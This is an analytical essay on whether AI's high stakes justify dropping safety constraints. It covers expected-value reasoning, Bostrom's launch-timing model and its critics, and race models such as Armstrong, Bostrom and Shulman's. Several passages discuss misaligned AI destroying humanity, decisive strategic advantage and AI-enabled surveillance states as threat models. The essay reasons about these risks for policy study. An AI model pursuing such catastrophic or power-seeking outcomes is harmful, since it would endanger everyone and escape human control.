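# The argument that the stakes of AI are too high to slow down

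## What the argument says and how to test it

The argument from high stakes is that so much depends on advanced AI that a safety constraint which slows it should give way. A safety constraint is any law, company rule, test or contract term meant to prevent harm by limiting how people build or use AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

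### Two versions

Trump's reply is an instance of the rival version of the argument, which rests on a competing country or company getting ahead. The benefit version rests on the good that people lose by waiting, such as cures that arrive later than they might have. Trump touched on that one too, predicting "more good than bad" from the technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). People often run the two together, but they need different premises. Written out in full, the benefit version goes like this:

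1. Advanced AI will do a very large amount of good.
2. The proposed safety constraint would make that good arrive later.
3. The loss from the delay is greater than the harm the constraint would prevent.
4. Therefore the constraint should give way.

The rival version is longer:

1. A rival is developing the same technology.
2. The constraint would slow the developers it binds more than it slows the rival.
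3. The lost time would make it more likely that the rival gets ahead.
4. A rival's getting ahead would be very bad.
5. The expected loss from premises 3 and 4 is greater than the harm the constraint would prevent.
6. Therefore the constraint should give way.

In public debate, a speaker usually states one premise and leaves the audience to fill in the others. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That is roughly premise 2 of the rival version. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the remark as an example of how American policymakers use the race with China as a central argument for light regulation. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that if the United States is behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere", which is premise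 4. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes both senators. Neither remark includes the comparison in premise 5, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow, because a country with a dangerous rival can still do well to adopt a rule that delays it by a week.

Premise 4 also needs more support than it usually gets. Countries compete in most industries without treating second place as a disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American car policy depends on winning a "car race" against China. Anyone who thinks AI is different needs to explain why. The essay identifies two possible reasons. One is that badly aligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could destroy humanity, so it matters that careful developers reach the dangerous point before careless ones do. The other is that AI could suddenly speed up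 progress, compressing a long stretch of technological history into a short time.

The second reason leads to the strongest form of premise 4. Some writers believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent humans, could go on to dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this belief in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they argue against racing because of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that an AI could give a superpower this advantage as one that needs its own defence, separate from the rest of the case for racing. That seems right, because if no such advantage exists, coming second is an ordinary loss that countries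 can weigh against other things, as they often do.

### Weighing a constraint

Two ideas, expected value and marginal effect, are enough to make premise 3 of the benefit version and premise 5 of the rival version testable. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-fifty chance of losing 100 has an expected value of minus 2, the same as losing 2 for certain. Marginal effect is the difference that one constraint makes to a risk, a delay or the chance of losing a lead.

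Some notation helps:

- D is the cost of a disaster caused by AI, and p is its probability if there is no constraint.
- R is the cost of a rival's winning, and q is the probability of that if there is no constraint.
- B is the value of the benefits that the constraint postpones.
- Δp is the amount by which the constraint cuts the probability of disaster.
- Δq is the amount by which it raises the rival's chance of winning.

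Without the constraint the expected loss is p × D + q × R. With it, the expected loss is (p − Δp) × D + (q + Δq) × R + B. The constraint is worth its delay if the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

**Δp × D > B + Δq × R**

Slowing down is worthwhile only if the reduction in disaster risk times the harm from a disaster exceeds the loss from postponing AI's benefits plus the increase in the rival's chance of winning times the harm from the rival's winning.

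p and q have dropped out, so the case for or against a rule depends on how much the rule changes the chance of disaster or the chance that China takes the lead. Thinking that disaster has a 20% chance is not by itself a reason for any particular rule, because the rule might leave that chance at 20%. The same applies to someone who opposes the rule because they think China has an even chance of taking the lead.

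Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do 100 units of harm, a rival's win 40, and postponing the benefits 0.1. Suppose also that the constraint cuts the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points and raises the rival's chance of winning by 1 point. It then prevents 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm and adds 0.1 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.5, so it is worth having by a factor of four. If it cut the risk of disaster by only 0.2 points and everything else stayed the same, it would prevent 0.2 units and still add 0.5, and the people arguing for speed would be right.

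The next step is to multiply all three values by 1,000, as if both sides now believed that AI matters a thousand times more than they had thought.

| Cut in disaster risk | Values | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | as given | 2 | 0.5 | constraint |
| 0.2 points | as given | 0.2 | 0.5 | speed |
| 2 points | × 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | constraint |
| 0.2 points | × 1,000 | 200 | 500 | speed |

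Neither verdict changes. Large stakes make it more important to get the decision right, but they favour neither speed nor caution. The first row differs from the second because of the marginal effects, and someone who says only that everything depends on AI leaves those effects out.

This result holds only when all the values grow together. If a rival's win becomes worse while the disaster stays equally bad, speed can become the better choice. In the first row, that would require the loss from a rival's win to exceed 190, nearly twice the loss from the disaster. Someone might believe a rival's win would be that much worse than the disaster, but that claim needs a separate argument.

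Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. With the same invented values, 10 extra percentage points of disaster risk lower the expected value by 10. Racing would have to cut the rival's chance of winning by 25 percentage points to make up for that loss.

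The benefit version works a little differently, because the good that AI might do enters on both sides. A disaster that ended human control would also end most of what people hoped to get from AI, so a bigger hoped-for benefit makes D bigger as well as B. And B is only the part that the delay takes away. If the 100 stood for a century of benefits arriving in an even stream, then 0.1 would be a little over five weeks of them. A five-year delay would cost 5, and the constraint in the first row would then fail the test comfortably. So the benefit version can be correct, and whether it is depends heavily on the length of the delay. (An even stream is a generous simplification, since some people will not live to see benefits that come late.)

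Δp is the hardest of the quantities to estimate, and it's easy to get its sign wrong. A constraint may make the developers it binds safer while handing the lead to someone more careless, and Δp has to include both effects. In a well-known case for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly because a healthy lead could later be "cashed in" for extra safety work. If so, a constraint that used up the lead now might raise the risk of disaster later. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes a government that would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of such an interest in the Trump administration.

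In Time in 2023, Katja Grace listed several factors that decide whether racing makes sense, and most of them fit into the inequality. Δp covers how much safety going slower adds and how far one party's safety work reduces the risk for everyone. R covers whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. How the other parties respond affects both Δp and Δq, and the simple formula handles this factor worst because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If one side's slowing down leads the other to slow down too, Δq may be close to zero, but if it leads the other to speed up, Δq may be larger than it first looked and the danger may also rise.

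Nobody can measure Δp for a real law to a tenth of a percentage point, but the test is still useful because it shows how large the effect would have to be for the constraint to be worthwhile. With the example's values, the constraint breaks even if it cuts disaster risk by half a percentage point. Someone who knows roughly what a rule requires can often judge whether half a point is plausible, even if they can't tell whether the true figure is one point or three. Sometimes a term is obviously near zero. For example, a rule that binds foreign and domestic developers on the same terms gives foreign developers little advantage, and a rule that requires only a document nobody reads prevents very little.

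### When survival is at stake

Governments weigh most dangerous products this way. Arbel and Tokson mention prescription drugs, coal-fired power plants, toxic chemicals and cars. They accept that an American lead in AI has some marginal benefit, but they object that talk of a race turns this benefit into an absolute requirement, so that deregulation looks necessary when it is one of several policy options.

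*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes "securitization", the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. A speaker with some authority presents something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value, typically the nation. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes the move as lifting an issue "above politics", and stresses that saying the words is itself an act, much as making a promise is. Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause on AI could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." fits this pattern. The threat is Chinese AI and the thing to protect is the freedom of Americans. Unusually, though, the exceptional measure is for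 the government to decline to use powers it has, rather than to claim extra ones.

In the inequality, a threat to survival acts like an unlimited value for R. Any increase in the rival's chance, however slight, then outweighs everything on the other side, so there is no point in estimating its size. But an advocate of caution can treat D the same way, since human extinction is about as clear a threat to survival as there could be. If both R and D are unlimited, the inequality gives no answer.

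In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press. Some government texts named an adversary and called for urgent action, while the technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Other official documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, mostly used the language of risk, which is associated with precautions and safety margins and fits more easily with ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk, which also leaves the most room for weighing trade-offs.

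The theory doesn't settle whether a threat is real, because securitizing an issue means persuading people by portraying it as a threat, and the threat may exist. It is also hard to tell when persuasion has succeeded. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the literature, notes that the original account was vague about the audience's acceptance and that there may be several audiences. For example, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq in 2003 but got Parliament's formal agreement. So a politician's talk of survival is a reason to look for the missing marginal effects, but it doesn't show that those effects would count against the politician's position.

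Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised a related worry about AI in particular in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the narrative also reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambitions for global leadership. But if talk of a race can itself make developers less careful, then the speaker can change p and q by making the argument. A government that justifies dropping a constraint by pointing to a race may give its rival a reason to drop one too, which raises the risk of disaster on both sides. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

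## Does delay cost more lives than it saves? Bostrom's 2026 calculation

The benefit version appears in a blunt, popular form in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), where the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them. The passage, which TechRadar reprints, gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples. A response in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and raised the issue of the lives that AI might end.

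An estimate of whether delay saves lives should count both the deaths it might prevent and the deaths that occur during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to count both. He considers when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field), given that the launch might kill everyone and that more people die of ordinary causes the longer they wait.

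### The surgery and the 97% threshold

Bostrom compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which writers who want AI development to stop sometimes use, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the chances add up. The operation brings a much larger chance of dying at once, but also a chance of many more years in better health. The patient might also do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom thinks all of humanity is in the patient's position, because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will be dead within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

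The calculation is "person-affecting", which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work.

The simplest model offers two choices, to launch now or never to launch. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If P is the catastrophe probability, here the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching gives an expected (1 − P) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

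**P < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%**

The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The widely quoted 97% figure has little to do with most safety constraints, because it applies to never building superintelligence. For a proposal that a company test a model for two months before releasing it, the relevant calculation is the one about timing.

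### When waiting pays

Suppose that people can choose the launch date, and that safety research lowers P while they wait. Let m0 be the annual risk of death before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 the annual risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1**

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Differentiating with respect to t shows that E is still rising, so that waiting is still worthwhile, as long as

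**P falls faster per year than m0 × (1 − P) − m1**

The reason is easier to see with a group of people who wait one more year. A fraction m0 of them die, and each loses a (1 − P) chance of 1,400 more years. In return, the group gets one extra year of ordinary life, which appears as m1 because it is 1/1,400 of those years. Any fall in P raises the survivors' chance of getting the 1,400 years.

At P = 20% the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019. So another year of waiting is worth it if safety work that year can lower the probability of catastrophe from 20% to about 18% or less. At P = 50% the required fall is only 1.2 percentage points a year, because the people who die waiting lose a smaller chance of a good outcome.

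Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The waits in the table below are from the paper, and the last column follows from that assumption.

| Share of risk removed per year | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Waiting pays while P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
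| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, a 20% risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year, about a tenth of the reduction needed to justify the deaths during the delay. At 99% a year, nearly all of the risk is gone within months, so a short wait is enough. Long waits are justified at rates in between, and they are longest when the starting risk is very high.

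The last column also shows the risk that remains at the best time to launch. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who wants only to maximise their own remaining years would do best to launch while the chance of killing everyone is still almost one in five.

### Discounting and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the thirty-second century has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to about 44%.

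Bostrom adds two more adjustments. One makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The other makes each additional year worth a little less than the one before. This is a form of risk aversion, and it fits the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Here is what happens to two cases as the adjustments accumulate:

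| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | wait 8.1 months | launch at once |
| With a 3% discount rate | wait 2.6 years | wait 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch at once | launch at once |
| And risk aversion | wait 1.1 years | wait 4.4 years |

Discounting usually favours waiting because it gives less weight to the far-off centuries of life that a successful launch would bring. But someone who discounts the future also wants a better life to begin sooner, so discounting favours speed if the launch would improve quality of life enough.

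In the second column, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years and then falls back to zero, although none of the assumptions is outlandish. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which seems wise. The calculation still supports the more general conclusion that the best waits are mostly months or a few years, and that they get much longer only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but not useless.

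### A pause once the system exists

The pace of safety research will probably vary over time. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after the system becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

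In the scenarios that represent this, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI were available today and the five-year rate were 5%, the best pause before launching would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These are the points at which the assumed rate of progress drops. So the model gives a good reason to pause while safety research is unusually productive, but the length of the pause comes from the assumption about how long that period lasts. Bostrom offers plausible reasons for that assumption but no measurements.

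If the decision-maker can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan is often to get there fast and then pause before launching it. In one example, AGI is five years away by default, the starting risk is 20%, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The ideal would be to have AGI immediately and launch it after 1.3 years of work on it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that the burst of safety progress would be as large after a rush as after a careful approach. It also assumes that someone could delay the launch, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage is at most a few months.

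A further model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. In one scenario, the tests double the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause by two years and the risk rises slightly. Testing raises expected value in all eight scenarios. Although people often cite the paper in favour of speed, this is rather good support for mandatory testing, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on the results, a condition Bostrom states explicitly.

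### Future generations and extra consumption

Bostrom argued for something quite different in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He started from the enormous number of people who could one day live happy lives across the reachable universe. Every year of delay in developing the necessary technology loses some of those lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, and by safety he meant the probability that space colonisation eventually happens.

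Suppose a civilisation could flourish at a steady level for a billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of the total, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. On these numbers, the cut would justify up to ten million years of delay. In the 2026 model, the same cut, starting from a 20% risk, would justify about six months. The answers can differ this much under the same assumptions about AI because they depend on whose lives are counted.

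Most people's values probably lie between these extremes. The mathematician Olle Häggström was uneasy about politicians taking either calculation literally. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls objecting in 2016 to a later Bostrom paper in the long-term tradition, in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

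The economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off differently in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, growth remains worth considerable risk. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all future doublings together can add no more than twice the first, and a population that is already comfortable would be risking extinction for little gain. The planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, so the case for accepting danger is much stronger for an AI that cures diseases than for one that mainly makes people richer. Bostrom's numbers therefore don't automatically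 apply to arguments based on the general economic benefits of AI.

### Objections and replies

Häggström mainly objects to Bostrom's choice of question. Bostrom helped make future generations central to the ethics of AI, and then published a calculation that leaves them out. Häggström calls the stated restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom make a case for speed and, when challenged, say he was only exploring what one moral view implies. In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper in much this way. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that staying "on message" had never been one of his strengths.

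The worry has some basis. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract without comment. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance but omits the paper's later statement that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom argues that the person-affecting view may not be correct but could be part of a more plausible view, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defence of the surgery analogy, which the paper's conclusion calls "appropriate" without restricting it to one moral view. A patient who chooses heart surgery risks only their own life, whereas AI could kill people who had no say in the decision to build it.

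Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, but doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it, and that the actual process probably won't be fully legitimate anyway. He may well be right about the process, but his reply leaves open whether a company with a favourable calculation would be entitled to act on it.

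Several critics also say the model misrepresents what people want. Kulveit points out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. The paper does consider concern for relatives. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and Bostrom thinks these preferences might roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still covers only people who are alive now, so the model gives no weight to a wish for humanity to continue.

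One forum commenter calculated how much that omission matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person should wait 8 months before launching, and can expect about 1,120 more years of life. If that person would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of all future generations, the best wait is 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. The same concession delayed the launch by at least four years for every combination of risk and progress that Bostrom considered in the basic timing model.

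This objection is as damaging as any I know of in the discussion, because it changes only one preference and keeps the rest of the model.

It works because expected lifespan changes very little around the best date, so waiting years longer than self-interest recommends loses little compared with the safety it gains. A defender of Bostrom could doubt that people would give up a tenth of 1,120 years, or 112 years, but nobody currently expects to have those years. Another commenter argued that falling birth rates show how little weight most people put on distant descendants.

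One commenter objected to the 97% threshold. Bostrom says in a footnote that P can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. The commenter pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% each gained another 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that plan horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

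Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that reading it as calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. The later models include more of the relevant considerations. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected outcomes are the same. The commenter replied that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launch under the basic timing model comes when it is still 32%. Bostrom is right that he never recommended accepting a 97% risk, but his reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because a 32% chance of killing everyone is also hard to accept.

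Other commenters questioned whether superintelligence and death within about 40 years are the only options. Ordinary medicine might extend life, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, and some people hope that cryonics (freezing the dead to revive them later) will work. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a slower approach, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. If a constraint applies only to the most powerful general systems and leaves medical AI alone, some of the lives that Andreessen worries about aren't at stake.

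The model also leaves out the possibility that some people won't get the longer life, and it leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including either would make an early launch less attractive.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to delay AI could go wrong, even if a delay would be good in theory. Some concern credibility. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who made those calls lose influence.

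A pause may also change who develops AI. Development could move underground, to less scrupulous companies or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it from civilian laboratories to the military. Parties to an international agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. Campaigning for a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race, or provoke AI companies into uniting in self-defence and sidelining their safety researchers. It could also polarise the public and radicalise some campaigners.

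Badly designed regulation may also produce paperwork that slows useful applications and crowds out real safety work. Enforcing a long pause could require a control apparatus powerful enough to risk totalitarianism. A pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. It would prolong exposure to dangers that better AI might help reduce. If hardware and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

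Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these outcomes, so the list can't show that pausing is a bad idea overall. It also includes some possible benefits, such as more funding for safety research as a compromise. The danger varies with the type of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer spending some of its lead on precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Government moratoriums and international bans can last longer, but they raise more of the problems on the list. Partly for these reasons, Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

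### A constraint that costs weeks

Suppose a law requires outside testing before a company can launch its most powerful system, and this delays superintelligence by four weeks. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 4.8 million people die in that time. In Bostrom's model, the delay is still worthwhile if the tests reduce the probability of catastrophe by enough. For a four-week delay, the timing rule requires a fairly small reduction, about 0.15 percentage points if the risk is 20%. Andreessen's language suggests that the deaths alone are enough reason to reject the law.

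Even that bar is probably too high. The model treats an average of 40 remaining years as a constant 2.5% annual risk of death. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. This is more than three times the real number, because most people die towards the end of their 40 years. The simplification matters little for the choice between now and never, but it exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With the actual death rate, about 0.76% a year, the bar falls by roughly three quarters.

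| Catastrophe probability | Cut needed to justify four weeks, in the model | With the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 points | 0.05 points |
| 20% | 0.15 points | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |

These figures leave out future generations, discounting, and any effect on rivals. Including future generations would lower the threshold much further, while discounting would raise or lower it depending on how good life after the launch is.

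For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a test with even a small chance of catching a fatal flaw easily justifies a four-week delay. For someone who puts it at 1%, the same test would have to remove between a twentieth and a fifth of that risk, which is a demanding standard. That person can reasonably use Bostrom's calculation to oppose a weak rule, and anyone can use it to oppose a rule that causes delay without affecting the danger, which is how Bostrom describes safety theatre.

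The calculation also applies only if superintelligence itself arrives four weeks later. If a company holds back one model for a month while its researchers carry on with the next, the cures may arrive only days later, or no later at all. The constraint would then account for few, if any, of the 4.8 million deaths, and a proportionally smaller cut in risk would justify it.

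## When a rival is a good reason not to slow down

Bostrom's timing model includes only one developer. If a competitor is close behind, a four-week delay also shortens the leader's lead by four weeks, and many people in Washington care most about that loss. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argued that it was time for the United States to accelerate because speed, security and safety become one strategy once AI starts building AI. On this view, going faster can itself improve safety.

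### The case for keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essay starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq but technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects huge numbers of automated scientists to compress decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore give a country as large a military advantage as the coalition had, and might even let it find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

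Losing such a contest to an authoritarian state might also be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Robotic forces that obey one person would remove that weakness, and AI could monitor every citizen for dissent.

The plan to use a lead to slow down for safety depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to slow down at the critical moment, perhaps for six months. A country that is two years ahead can do that and stay ahead, but one that is two months ahead probably can't. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it and win.

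If careful developers stop, careless ones can carry on. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. So even someone who thinks superintelligence could well kill everyone may see a reason to keep racing.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of the problem. It works like this:

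1. Each team draws a capability c at random, between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions cost speed. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

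Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.5, and a level just below 0.5 gives it nearly a 50% chance of a successful AI, worth about 0.5. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the follower. So the follower competes by reducing safety, and the leader has to reduce its own safety level too.

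This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the follower would now have to go below 0.3, and its win would be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by competing. The general rule is:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity** (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the leader had won with full precautions, but if it had taken them, the follower would have overtaken it.

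The rule supports Aschenbrenner's view of leads. If the gap between the teams were 0.5 or more instead of 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety. Enmity matters just as much, because raising it to 1 halves the leader's safety and makes disaster 70% likely.

The formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might draw. With μ = 1, the results are:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
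|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and such a team rarely beats four others.

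Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, can tell when cutting corners will help it. Once teams know their own capability, also knowing each other's can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the other settings. In the table, it makes the race safer at enmity 0.5.

The two-team example can also show the effect of a law. If the law requires only the leader to have a safety level of 0.6, nothing changes. If it requires 0.8, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to about 50%. The rival version of the argument is correct here, because the law increases the danger and lets the rival win. But if the same law applies to both teams, the leader wins and the risk falls to 20%.

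If the law requires complete safety from the leader alone, the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the risk falls to about 30%. This is because a leader that falls far enough behind no longer pushes the follower to cut corners. The lower risk will do little to reassure anyone who fears the follower's victory, and it would not last if a third team were close behind.

The model is very simple. There is only one winner, nothing after the win matters, and all teams are equally careful by nature. The model is most useful for showing that a one-sided rule can backfire, depending on the size of the lead.

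### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Unlike the teams in the model, governments can make agreements. Whether an agreement would last depends on what each government would do if it were confident that the other was holding back. Game theorists distinguish two situations. In these tables, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

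| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. The numbers in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma. The first table differs only in the value of racing alone, which is 12 instead of 2.

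That one number determines whether racing is always the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma it is, whatever the other side does, so a promise to hold back is hard to trust. In the stag hunt, racing is better only for a country that expects its rival to race.

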